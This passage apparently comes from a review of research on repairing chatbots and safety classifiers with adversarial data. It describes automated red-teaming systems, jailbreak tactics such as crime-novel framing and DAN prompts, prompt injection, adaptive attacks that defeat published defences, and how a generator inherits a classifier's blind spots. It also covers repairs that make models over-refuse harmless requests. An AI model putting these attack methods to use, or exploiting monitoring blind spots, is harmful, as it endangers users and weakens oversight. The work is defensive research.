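The first two chatbots look about equally safe on the fixed test but very different under the new attacks. The comparison disadvantages the SEAS generator, because the attacker had been trained against its earlier versions and could exploit weaknesses it inherited from them. Meta's model also refused many harmless requests in the same study, which may explain some of its resistance. Even so, the low score on the fixed test poorly predicted how the repaired generator would do against an attacker that had continued training.

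Training in rounds still helped. When Diao and colleagues instead trained the original generator once on all the data from the three rounds, its attack success rate on the fixed test was 26.8%, compared with 7.0% after separate rounds. Each round updated the reference model in the DPO formula to the latest repaired version, which let the generator move further from its starting point. In the single training run, the generator also learned from replies that its later versions had written, which may have suited it less well.

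Diao and colleagues found no general increase in wrongful refusals, and scores on two tests of general ability rose. Ordinary conversation data alone produced the same rise on one of the tests, so that rise can't be attributed to the safety pairs.

Samvelyan and colleagues also retrained generators on attacks from their grid-based search. They report that the retrained generators were significantly safer, lost no general ability or helpfulness, and better resisted both unseen attacks and a new run of the search. A new run is a harder test than replaying old attacks because the search can adapt to the retrained model, but with the same grid it would still be limited to the same kinds of attack.

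### Starting from a single failure

By 2026, language models could plan much of the repair as well as generate the failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic's fellowship programme that starts from one bad reply. The system proposes types of message that might cause the same failure, and writes 20 harmful messages and 20 harmless counterparts for each type. It then checks how often the generator failed or wrongly refused, and proposes more types. Ten cycles produce roughly 50 to 60 types. The system holds back some types that differ from the rest, to test whether the repair extends to them.

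To repair the generator, the system trains it to imitate suitable replies, mixed with ordinary conversation data, and adjusts the proportions after each attempt. The aim is a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than one percentage point on tests of general ability, and as few mistakes on harmless messages as possible.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks. On held-back types of sycophantic conversation, the repaired 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 5.3% of the time, just above the target. On a separate public test, which the system hadn't written, its sycophancy rate fell from 68% to 42%. This improvement was much smaller than the results on the system's own test conversations suggested.

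A simpler method kept the 10% of generated messages that drew the worst replies, then trained the generator on corrected answers. The generator's failure rate was still 12.7% on jailbreak types held out of training and 19% on new jailbreaks of the types it had trained on. Zhang and colleagues say their system did better because it chose new messages based on earlier results and adjusted the training mixture. Collecting the hardest examples wasn't enough, which was also true of the probes that Checkervarty studied.

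The repair barely worked on Llama 3.1 8B, which lost its general abilities more easily than Qwen. The settings that worked for Qwen cut Llama's score on a test of general knowledge from 46% to 12%. To avoid this, the system made 85% of the training mixture ordinary data, but the sycophancy rate then fell by only a little over 2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues recommend including safety examples in a model's general training instead of adding them afterwards.

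### Automated researchers in August 2026

A larger project from the same programme had AI agents choose the training method as well as the data. Its paper appeared under two titles. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the repairs as "preserving general capability", while *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes them as "largely preserving" it. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they repaired had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each type of failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and improving on one another's methods. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

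The ten types of failure included jailbreaks, sycophancy, deception and leaking private information. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the type. For every type, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on a test the agents hadn't worked on. The researchers then ran conversations of up to five turns in which another model tried to provoke the failure, and the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every case.

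Only the jailbreak repairs in this part of the study are close to dialogue safety as Xu and colleagues studied it. Others address mistakes such as following instructions hidden in a document or making claims that a source doesn't support. The agents also didn't have to collect failures by attacking the model. Nearly all their methods used examples built from templates, and most also used public datasets and the model's own replies. The study therefore shows that agents can find effective repairs for failures that people have already defined and measured, but it is weaker evidence about failures that an automated attacker discovers.

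An experiment on jailbreaks shows how narrow such repairs can be. Three teams of agents each tried to improve the same model's score on a different test of harmful requests. In a typical run, the teams' best methods closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on their own tests. But each team's winning model had almost the same average score as the original model on the tests that team had not worked on. The main study avoided this by scoring each repair on three to five tests, using a geometric mean that falls to zero if any test shows no improvement.

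The main study also rejected any repair that clearly reduced knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions. Scores for following instructions still fell after all ten repairs, although Anthropic's summary describes the accepted repairs as not degrading the models' capabilities. They fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points after the repairs for jailbreaks and four other types of failure. The check allowed these losses because each test had only a few hundred questions, too few to reliably detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

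Two runs on larger models, each lasting a week, tested something closer to dialogue safety. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure at once, including encouraging self-harm, harassment, sexual content and risks to children. After each attempt, another model held 548 adversarial conversations with the repaired model and rated its behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average rating improved from 6.20 to 4.92 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for a 72-billion-parameter one. These conversations also guided the search, so the ratings don't measure how well the repairs work against unfamiliar attacks.

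The agents could get much larger improvements by making the model refuse more. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted repair closed 13% of the gap on self-harm and 33% on harassment. A rejected repair closed 58% and 88%, but it made the model clearly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers rejected 73 repairs for this model, 69 of which failed the over-refusal check. Without that check, the highest-scoring repair would have made the model less useful.

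In the test closest to commercial practice, a weaker Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its safety training. About 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The released model's training had to cover far more than these ten failures, so the small difference doesn't mean 2,400 examples could replace it. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

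*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could produce convincing results containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The August study reduces this risk by using tests chosen in advance instead of asking people to judge whether a repair looks good. This only helps when the tests are sensitive enough to detect a repair's effects, and a repair could make a model 10 percentage points worse at following instructions and still pass.

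## Can the same failures improve the classifier and the generator together?

When a harmful reply gets through a two-stage system, both the generator and the classifier have failed, so the same conversation could train both. How much this helps depends on how often the two models fail on the same conversations.

### Errors that coincide

Suppose a generator gives harmful replies to 2% of attacks, and its safety classifier misses 10% of harmful replies on a standard test. The share of attacks that get past both models is

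P(both fail) = P(generator fails) × P(classifier misses | generator fails)

The last term is the classifier's miss rate on this generator's failures, which a standard test doesn't measure. If the two models' errors are independent, that rate is also 10%, and 0.2% of attacks get through. If the generator fails only in ways the classifier can't recognise, all of its failures get through, which is 2% of attacks, or ten times as many, even though both models' test scores are the same.

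Some overlap is likely, because some harmful replies are hard for any model to recognise. One example is the reply about killing someone unseen, which Xu and colleagues' classifier failed to flag.

The overlap also determines how much a repair helps users. With independent errors, 100,000 attacks would produce 2,000 harmful replies, and the classifier would catch 1,800 of them. If retraining then halved the generator's failures but removed only replies that the classifier was already catching, users would still see the same 200 harmful replies.

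### How a blind spot passes to the generator

The two models' errors can also become more alike during training, because a safety classifier often supplies the generator's training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the signal comes from a reward model, which scores replies during training but, unlike a safety classifier, doesn't usually screen what users see.

Suppose the classifier in the example also determines which replies the generator is trained to avoid. If the generator learns to avoid exactly the replies that the classifier flags, it stops producing the 1,800 bad replies that the classifier catches but still produces the 200 that it misses. The generator's failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, but users see no improvement because the classifier was already blocking those 1,800 replies. The classifier catches none of the failures that remain. If the same classifier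 also measured the result, as in part of the BlenderBot 3 study, the generator would get a perfect score.

Reinforcement learning can make this worse. If a reward model gives a high score to a harmful reply, training makes that reply more likely, so the 200 could grow.

### Finding failures that the two models share

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, built a system that looks for cases where the generator and the reward model fail together. The attacker, which they call the Safety Mentor, is a language model with 8 billion parameters and no safety restrictions. Each attack goes through these steps:

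1. The attacker combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into one request. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks how to fake a video of someone speaking, supposedly to educate a jury.
2. The attacker also writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to the request.
3. A safety classifier discards requests that aren't really harmful.
4. The generator answers the request, and a judge model rates the answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful).
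5. The reward model scores the generator's answer and the two answers that the attacker wrote.

The result determines which model needs the failure as training data:

| Generator's answer | Reward model's error | Model to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Gives the attacker's harmful answer a high score | Reward model |
| Harmful | None: gives the generator's answer a low score | Generator |
| Harmful | Gives the generator's answer a high score | Both |

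After 500 rounds of random combinations, the system starts to favour ingredients that have worked. Each topic, persona, goal and tactic has a weight w, which sets how often the attacker uses it. A successful attack changes the weight to

w′ = min( w × [1 + 0.2 × s_judge / 5 + 0.2 × min(s_RM / 40, 1)], 0.15 )

Here s_judge is the judge's rating and s_RM is the reward model's score. An attack that draws the most harmful rating raises the weight by 20% if the reward model gives a score of zero, and by 40% if it gives 40 or more. The search therefore moves towards attacks that defeat both models. The cap of 0.15 stops one ingredient from dominating the search. The system also raises the weight of the ingredient's whole category so that the search tries related ideas. Liang and colleagues tried 0.3 in place of 0.2 and found that the search risked narrowing to a few ingredients.

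### Repairing the reward model first

ARES then repairs the reward model, using the cases in which it scored a harmful answer too highly. Next, it trains the generator by reinforcement learning on the requests that drew harmful answers, using scores from the repaired reward model. Both stages also include general examples of helpfulness and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. ARES repairs the reward model first because a generator trained on the old scores would keep earning rewards for the harmful answers that the old reward model scored too highly.

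Liang and colleagues tested this on a generator with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The search collected 4,000 failures in nine hours, and 63.5% of its attacks exposed a failure. The table gives the share of answers that the judge rated completely safe on two lists of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongReject. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from XSTest that the generator wrongly refused.

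| Repair | HarmBench, safe | StrongReject, safe | XSTest, wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 79% | 7% |
| Both models, 10,800 pairs from a public safety dataset | 88% | 94% | 9% |
| Generator only, 3,000 ARES attacks | 86% | 94% | 9% |
| Both models, ARES attacks with random ingredients | 88% | 91% | Not reported |
| Both models, 4,000 ARES failures | 95% | 97% | 10% |

Liang and colleagues found that 95% of HarmBench answers were safe after they repaired both the reward model and the generator, compared with 86% after they repaired only the generator. The extra data used in the full repair probably doesn't explain the gap, because repairing both models with only 2,000 failures still made 91% of answers safe. Repairing the reward model also seems to have mattered more than the choice of attack method. When they repaired only the generator with attacks from three other automated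 methods, between 81% and 83% of answers were safe, not far below the 86% for their own attacks.

The same failures improved the reward model too. On RewardBench, a public test in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher, its average safety score rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. The largest gain was on one set of dangerous requests, from 78.7% to 94.8%. Its scores on ordinary chat and reasoning hardly changed.

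This is good evidence that repairing both models can beat repairing one, but it comes from one small generator. Liang and colleagues did not test repairing the generator first, so only the argument above supports their choice to start with the reward model. They also don't report how many of the 4,000 failures both models got wrong, which would show how much their errors overlap.

The judge is another weak point. Its rules give a 0 only to a complete refusal, so "safe" in the table means "refused". The judge also rated the answers during the search for failures. It comes from the Qwen family, as do the main attacker, the generator and the base of the reward model, so all four could miss the same harms. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all of the "safe" ones and 96% of the "unsafe" ones, and a DeepSeek model agreed nearly as often. Replacing the attacker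 with one from another family also gave similar results. These checks are reassuring, but the 100 answers came from the generator before its repair, so the researchers could not have seen any damage from training it against a flawed reward model.

In a second search, the attacker built attacks from the same kinds of components as before, and only 4.3% of those attacks exposed a failure in the repaired system.

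### Training an attacker and a generator as a game

ARES changes what its attacker tries, but it doesn't retrain the attacker. Perez and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that the attacker and the chatbot learn together, and several groups have since done this. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a method called Self-RedTeam that treats the training as a game:

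min over A, max over G, of E[ r(x, y) ]

The attacker A writes an attack x, the generator G writes a reply y, and a reward model gives the pair a score r between −1 and 1. The generator learns to raise the average score and the attacker learns to lower it, which makes this a zero-sum game.

Such a game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, every possible attack draws a reply with a score of at least zero, which they count as safe. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero, so the generator can always get zero by refusing, and its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some attack drew a reply with a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

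The guarantee provides less real safety than it may seem to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach the equilibrium. Even at equilibrium, replies are guaranteed to be safe only according to the reward model. If that model gives a harmful reply a positive score, the equilibrium allows that reply, so reaching it would not correct the error.

Self-RedTeam uses one language model as both attacker and generator. The model rewrites 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless, and then answers its own rewrites. A fixed safety classifier, WildGuard, labels the results. The attacker wins if a harmful prompt draws a harmful reply or a harmless prompt draws a refusal, so the generator can't win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the intent of the original prompt, since it could otherwise turn harmful requests into easy ones.

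### Why attackers settle on one trick

An attacker that trains against a fixed target can keep using a trick that works, but if the generator learns to resist that trick, the attacker has to find another. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 86.3% of the output from an attacker trained against a fixed target used a single tactic, with many variations on a request for a disinformation campaign. When the generator was trained as well, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks.

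In the GRPO training that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, each of the attacker's eight attempts at a goal gets a training signal of

(r − μ) / σ

where r is its reward, μ is the group's average and σ is the spread of the rewards. Early in training, one successful trick stands out from the failures and becomes more likely. Once all eight attempts use the trick and succeed, their rewards are nearly the same, and nothing in the signal favours a different idea. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers ended up presenting almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The bonus for random wording added some documentaries and training courses, but lowered the attack success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%.

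### Keeping the game stable

Using one model as both attacker and chatbot saves memory, but the two roles conflict. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model able to write harmful attacks can't be a safe chatbot, and that a safe model may refuse to write them. PAD, a method from 2024, trains one model to attack, judge and defend. If that model doesn't recognise a harm, its attacks, verdicts and repairs could all miss it.

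Paulus and colleagues therefore train two separate models in their method, AdvGame. They also drop the zero-sum rule, under which an attacker can win by making the generator write gibberish rather than a helpful answer or a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the generator gives a real answer to a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Safety training is supposed to prevent the generator from confusing the two.

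Two further choices keep the training steady. First, the judge picks the better of two replies, because language models are more reliable at comparing replies than at scoring them. Both models learn from the resulting pairs through DPO. Second, the replies come from a moving average of each model's recent parameters rather than its latest parameters, which smooths out sudden changes. Paulus and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a generator with 7 billion parameters. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN contains "Do Anything Now" jailbreak prompts that people have used on real chatbots.

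| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

A learning attacker helped, but made the smallest difference of the three. Most of the protection remained when the attacker had learned only to write in the right format, whereas a noisier training signal reduced it far more. Results for Self-RedTeam also favour an attacker that learns. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. Both training mixtures included ordinary conversation data. There was no difference on DAN.

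Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in this kind of game. Bullwinkel and colleagues got it to work in their method, AdvGRPO, by training the attacker alone first and then updating the two models in turn, ten steps at a time. If both models start untrained, the generator quickly outperforms the attacker, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker then almost never succeeds, and neither model gets a useful training signal. AdvGRPO also rescales each type of reward separately before adding them up, so that a reward with little variation still affects the total.

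Over three runs, leaving out the attacker's early training raised the average success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%. But the results without that training varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Three methods on the same generator

All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their results with the scores that Paulus and colleagues had published for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam. The two papers evaluated the models differently, as their scores for the untrained generator show:

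| Generator | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluated by Paulus and colleagues* | | | | | |
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| *Evaluated by Bullwinkel and colleagues* | | | | | |
| Original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
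| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

The first four columns are attack success rates, so lower is better. AdvGRPO's apparently large advantage over AdvGame in answering harmless requests is mostly due to different starting points, since the original generator also answered more of them in Bullwinkel and colleagues' evaluation. The share answered fell by about one percentage point from the starting point for AdvGame and by between zero and two for AdvGRPO. Their apparent tie on HarmBench is doubtful for the same reason, since AdvGame cut the attack success rate by 85% from its starting point and the better version of AdvGRPO cut it by 75%.

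AdvGRPO does clearly worse on WildJailbreak and DAN. Some of the gap on WildJailbreak may come from the training data, because AdvGame trained on plain harmful requests from the same collection, while AdvGRPO took its harmful goals from AdvBench. That difference doesn't explain the gap on DAN, but the attacker's narrow range of attacks might, because the generator trained mostly on requests framed as crime novels and on few other jailbreaks.

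The larger attacker produced a safer generator, most visibly on WildJailbreak, where the attack success rate fell by about ten points. The generator also refused more often, answering 88.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests written to look harmful, down from 95.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the improvement of under two points on DAN is well within the variation that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw between repeated runs.

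Liu and colleagues report that the success rate on DAN against Self-RedTeam's generator fell from 39.0% to 22.2%, but Paulus and colleagues found no change when they tested a version that Liu's group had released. Paulus and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o, and asked it whether responses were harmful instead of whether they were refusals.

Paulus and colleagues also tested attacks that adapt to the repaired model. Against PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting a request until it works, AdvGame lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 45.0% to 7.2%. Against GCG, which adds unreadable strings to the request, AdvGame lowered the rate from 61.6% to 25.3%. They had deliberately trained only on readable attacks. Self-RedTeam did about as well as AdvGame against GCG but much worse against PAIR, which still succeeded 37.2% of the time.

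### Which models learn from the failures

The game methods all leave the judge unchanged, so they improve the generator without repairing the model that decides what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues also mention DuoGuard, a 2025 method that trains an attacker together with a safety classifier. These methods and the BlenderBot 3 study differ in which models they update:

| Method | Attacker | Generator | Model that labels or scores replies |
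|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Fixed model, adaptive choice of ingredients | Learns | Reward model learns first |
| Self-RedTeam | Learns, same model as the generator | Learns | Fixed |
| AdvGame | Learns | Learns | Fixed |
| AdvGRPO | Learns | Learns | Fixed |
| DuoGuard | Learns | Not trained | Safety classifier learns |
| BlenderBot 3 | Members of the public | Learns | Safety classifier learns |

Training with a fixed judge can still produce real improvements in the generator. When Liu and colleagues replaced WildGuard with a classifier from another developer during training, the generator did slightly better on most tests, including those that WildGuard scored. It had therefore learned more than how to get good scores from one classifier, although harms that both classifiers miss would still go unnoticed.

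ARES comes closest to answering whether the same failures can improve both models, but its reward model is used only during training. A direct test for a two-stage system would compare four versions, with neither model repaired, only the classifier repaired, only the generator repaired, and both repaired. Testing all four with new attacks would show whether the second repair removes harmful replies that remained after the first, or only those that the other model already stopped.

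## Does repairing discovered failures remove them or move them?

Retrained classifiers and chatbots usually withstand the attacks that exposed their failures, but new attacks usually still get through. It is tempting to conclude that the repair moved the failures somewhere else. But a failure that someone finds in a repaired system could have come about in three ways:

- The original system already failed on this kind of input, and retraining didn't fix it.
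- The original system handled this kind of input correctly, and retraining broke it.
- The original system already failed on this kind of input, but attackers ignored the weakness because they had an easier one. They turned to it after the repair.

Running the new attack against the original system shows whether retraining created the failure. Comparing what attackers tried before and after the repair shows whether they changed tactics.

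If a_k is the share of attacks that are of kind k, and f_k is the share of those attacks that succeed, the overall attack success rate is

Σ a_k f_k

Retraining changes f_k, and attackers change a_k. Suppose a chatbot faces only two kinds of attack, insults and role play:

| Situation | Insults that succeed | Role play that succeeds | Share of attacks using role play | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
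| Before the repair | 50% | 20% | 10% | 47% |
| After the repair, same attacks | 5% | 20% | 10% | 6.5% |
| After the repair, attackers switch to role play | 5% | 20% | 90% | 18.5% |
| Attackers switch, and retraining made role play work better | 5% | 30% | 90% | 27.5% |

When the attackers switch to role play, their success rate nearly triples although the chatbot hasn't changed. A developer who saw only the overall rate might think the repair was wearing off. The developer could check by running the later attacks against the original chatbot, which would fail on 23% of them. Compared with that baseline, a failure rate of 18.5% after retraining is an improvement, while 27.5% means that retraining did harm.

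### Movement in the 2019 attacks

In Dinan and colleagues' study, repairing failures appears to have moved them rather than removed them. Workers scored fewer points in each of the three rounds, but their average rose from 1.6 to 2.89 out of 5 when they could write their messages as replies in a conversation. A classifier trained on single messages had little chance of catching one worker's reply, "reading the menu doesnt count", to someone who had just said they preferred reading to cooking.

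Across all the workers' attempts, little of the repair carried over. The retrained classifier caught 78% of the third-round messages that got past the original one, but a version with even more training caught only 19% when workers could use the conversation.

Retraining doesn't seem to have created these failures. Of the messages that got past a retrained classifier, in any round, the original classifier had caught only 2% to 4%. It had missed the rest too, so the weakness was there from the start. Workers hadn't used the conversation earlier because the task didn't include one.

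That tally probably understates how many failures retraining created. Workers scored only when both classifiers missed a message, so a worker who found a message that only the retrained classifier missed had no reason to write more like it.

The workers also wrote different kinds of messages when they were trying to fool a classifier. Annotators compared 100 first-round attacks with 100 offensive messages written without that goal. Bullying made up 28% of the attacks and 60% of the other messages, while 25% of the attacks and 16% of the other messages were aimed at a protected group. The share of attacks containing "not" nearly doubled between the second and third rounds. Attackers can change what they write in these ways whether or not the classifier has new weaknesses.

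### An older classifier that caught what a newer one missed

One result does look like a sign that retraining created failures. A classifier trained on the first two rounds of attacks had missed every message that workers collected in the third round. An older version, trained only on the first round, caught 22 of the 100 offensive messages in the third-round test set and scored an F1 of 32.1.

The way workers selected the messages weakens this evidence. Suppose two classifiers each catch 80 of 100 offensive messages, and 15 messages get past both. Each then misses 5 messages that the other catches. If workers keep only the 20 messages that get past one classifier, the other will catch 5 of them, or 25%. Selection alone could therefore produce a figure close to 22%, even if the two classifiers were equally good.

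In the reverse comparison, the newer version caught 57 of the 100 offensive messages in the second-round test set, all of which had fooled the older version. If the second retraining had just replaced one set of failures with another of the same size, 57 and 22 should have been closer together. But the newer version had an advantage because it had trained on other second-round messages.

A fairer test would give both versions every offensive message that workers tried in the third round, including those that failed. Another test would retrain the newer version on the same data from a different random starting point. If this copy also caught about a fifth of the messages, chance differences between training runs would explain the result. Dinan and colleagues report neither test.

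Later rounds did not undo earlier repairs. As the classifier trained on more rounds, the share of first-round attacks it caught rose from 70% to 81% and then 86%. Only false alarms clearly increased, with precision on Wikipedia comments falling from 85% to 71%.

Other studies also suggest that the failures remaining after repair were already there before it. The attacks that beat Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier also worked on earlier versions, and Diao and colleagues' final attacker did better against the original chatbot than against the repaired one. The clearest exception is BlenderBot 3's classifier, which became worse at detecting the 2019 attacks after it trained on conversations with the public.

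Researchers seldom check directly whether a repair has created new failures. *PatchBench* (2026) is designed to make this easier. Each item pairs a prompt with a reply in which a particular model gave clearly harmful help, so a developer can repair that failure and then check whether the model has become worse on similar prompts. The collection is meant for repairs that alter a model's internal activations, but the same check would work after retraining. It leaves out borderline replies because it is hard to tell whether a repair has removed them.

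### What happened when people trained other models on adversarial data

Before chatbots became the main target, researchers ran larger experiments on whether adversarial examples improve a model in general or only against similar examples. The tasks were unrelated to safety and people wrote all the examples, but the experiments had better controls than most safety studies.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly split workers into three groups, which all wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool the language model ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model to fool. Workers in the first two groups earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, which could double their pay.

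The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. The table shows how often BERT's answers exactly matched the correct ones, averaged over ten training runs. "All attempts" is a random sample of the questions workers wrote while trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a sample of all attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
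|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa, a related model | 11.0% | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 23.5% | 30.3% | 35.1% |
| Wikipedia (SQuAD) | 42.6% | 51.9% | 56.4% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 16.1% | 24.7% | 28.6% |

Training BERT on adversarial questions improved its performance on some other adversarial questions but worsened it on most other tests. Ordinary questions were significantly better training data on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 percentage points on 6 of them. Adding the new questions to the model's original training data, instead of using them alone, narrowed the gap between the two kinds of questions on some datasets.

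The difference between the first two columns matters most for failure cases. The same workers wrote both sets under the same instructions, but the questions that fooled BERT were worse training data than a random sample of their attempts. Keeping only the failures, as most automated methods do, threw away useful examples.

Kaushik and colleagues found a likely reason in the questions. In test sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers learned to ask about other things. A model trained only on its predecessor's failures saw few questions about dates, so it could lack a skill that its predecessor had.

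In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few. They ran 20 rounds of a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. One group of workers wrote statements to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements with no model to fool. The test set contained nearly 1,000 statements that researchers wrote without trying to fool any model.

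For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements produced the best model. After that, this model's performance levelled off, while adversarial data continued to help. By the end, training on adversarial statements written against a changing model gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary statements. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still judged the adversarial data better value. It also improved a newer model that nobody had attacked during collection, so the benefit wasn't limited to correcting one model's particular weaknesses.

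These results conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues ran one round of attacks, and Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data worked better after one round. As the model improves over further rounds, attackers run out of obvious weaknesses and have to try other things. The adversarial statements collected by Wallace and colleagues ended up more varied than the ordinary ones, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' single round had skewed the questions towards a few types.

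The tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages, with about 700 training statements for each, and their main test covered those same passages. On outside datasets, models trained on the adversarial data did no better than models trained on ordinary data, or even than the model they started from. So both studies largely suggest that the gains stay close to the subject of the training data. However, training on failures hurt performance elsewhere after one round in the earlier study, but not after 20 rounds in the later one.

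For dialogue safety, that suggests repeated rounds should work best on a narrow subject such as chemical weapons, where attackers might eventually try most approaches. An open-ended chatbot is more like the outside datasets, because no collection of failures comes close to covering everything people talk about. The three rounds of attacks in the 2019 study would also fall within the period when ordinary data still produced better results on ordinary tests. The classifiers fit this pattern, since the one trained on ordinary offensive messages scored higher on such messages than the one trained on attacks.

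### Attacks on repaired systems in 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies test defences with adaptive attacks, which someone designs or trains against the defended system itself.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences in this way. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Three of the defences had trained a model on attacks. For one of these, MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate was 2% on a fixed test and 96% under adaptive attack. Against another, Circuit Breakers, the attacks succeeded every time on HarmBench. Separate classifiers that screened for attacks did no better on the whole. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

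Some of these defences guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Circuit Breakers deals with a different problem, in which a user coaxes a chatbot into a harmful reply.

Results from 2026 are less one-sided. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) repaired five models, using about 100 harmful requests for each, paired with machine-written disguised versions. They used two methods. ACT trains the model so that its internal activations on a disguised request match those on the plain one, while BCT trains it to give the same output for both. They then trained a new attacker against each repaired model.

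*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) tests a defence that trains on simulated internal states instead of collected conversations. Here are the attack success rates from these studies:

| Defence and target | No defence | Defended, attacks not adapted to it | Defended, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign, prompt injection | – | 2% | 96% |
| ACT, jailbreaks, best three of five models | Near 100% | 4% or less on four of the five | Near 0% |
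| ACT, prompt injection, GPT-OSS-20B | Near 100% | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| BCT, prompt injection, GPT-OSS-20B | Near 100% | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| Simulated states, jailbreaks, Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 7.1% | 12.6–15.5% |

For ACT and BCT, the "no defence" column shows the success of adaptive attacks. Their prompt-injection rates with and without adaptation come from different test sets, so the exact increase means little, but the change in ranking is informative. BCT looked much safer than ACT on the fixed test but was less safe against an attacker trained to beat it. A developer who relied on the fixed test would have chosen the method more vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

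On Mistral, the defence lowered the success rate by 56 percentage points against attacks that didn't take it into account. The best adaptive attack raised the rate again by about 8 points, so roughly 85% of the improvement remained.

Nasr and colleagues argue that training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize, and that, at least in research on images, only training with continually updated attacks has given meaningful protection. The ACT results are a partial counterexample, since training on a fixed set of about 100 attacks per model protected three models against a new attacker. That attacker wasn't weak, since it had beaten every undefended model nearly every time.

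The attack may not have been the strongest available, though. Shah and colleagues tested their own method against one kind of attacker with a fixed training budget, while Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence. They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected group of tasks, the human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while one of the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time. ACT's near-zero rates are promising, but they remain provisional until outsiders have attacked it as hard.

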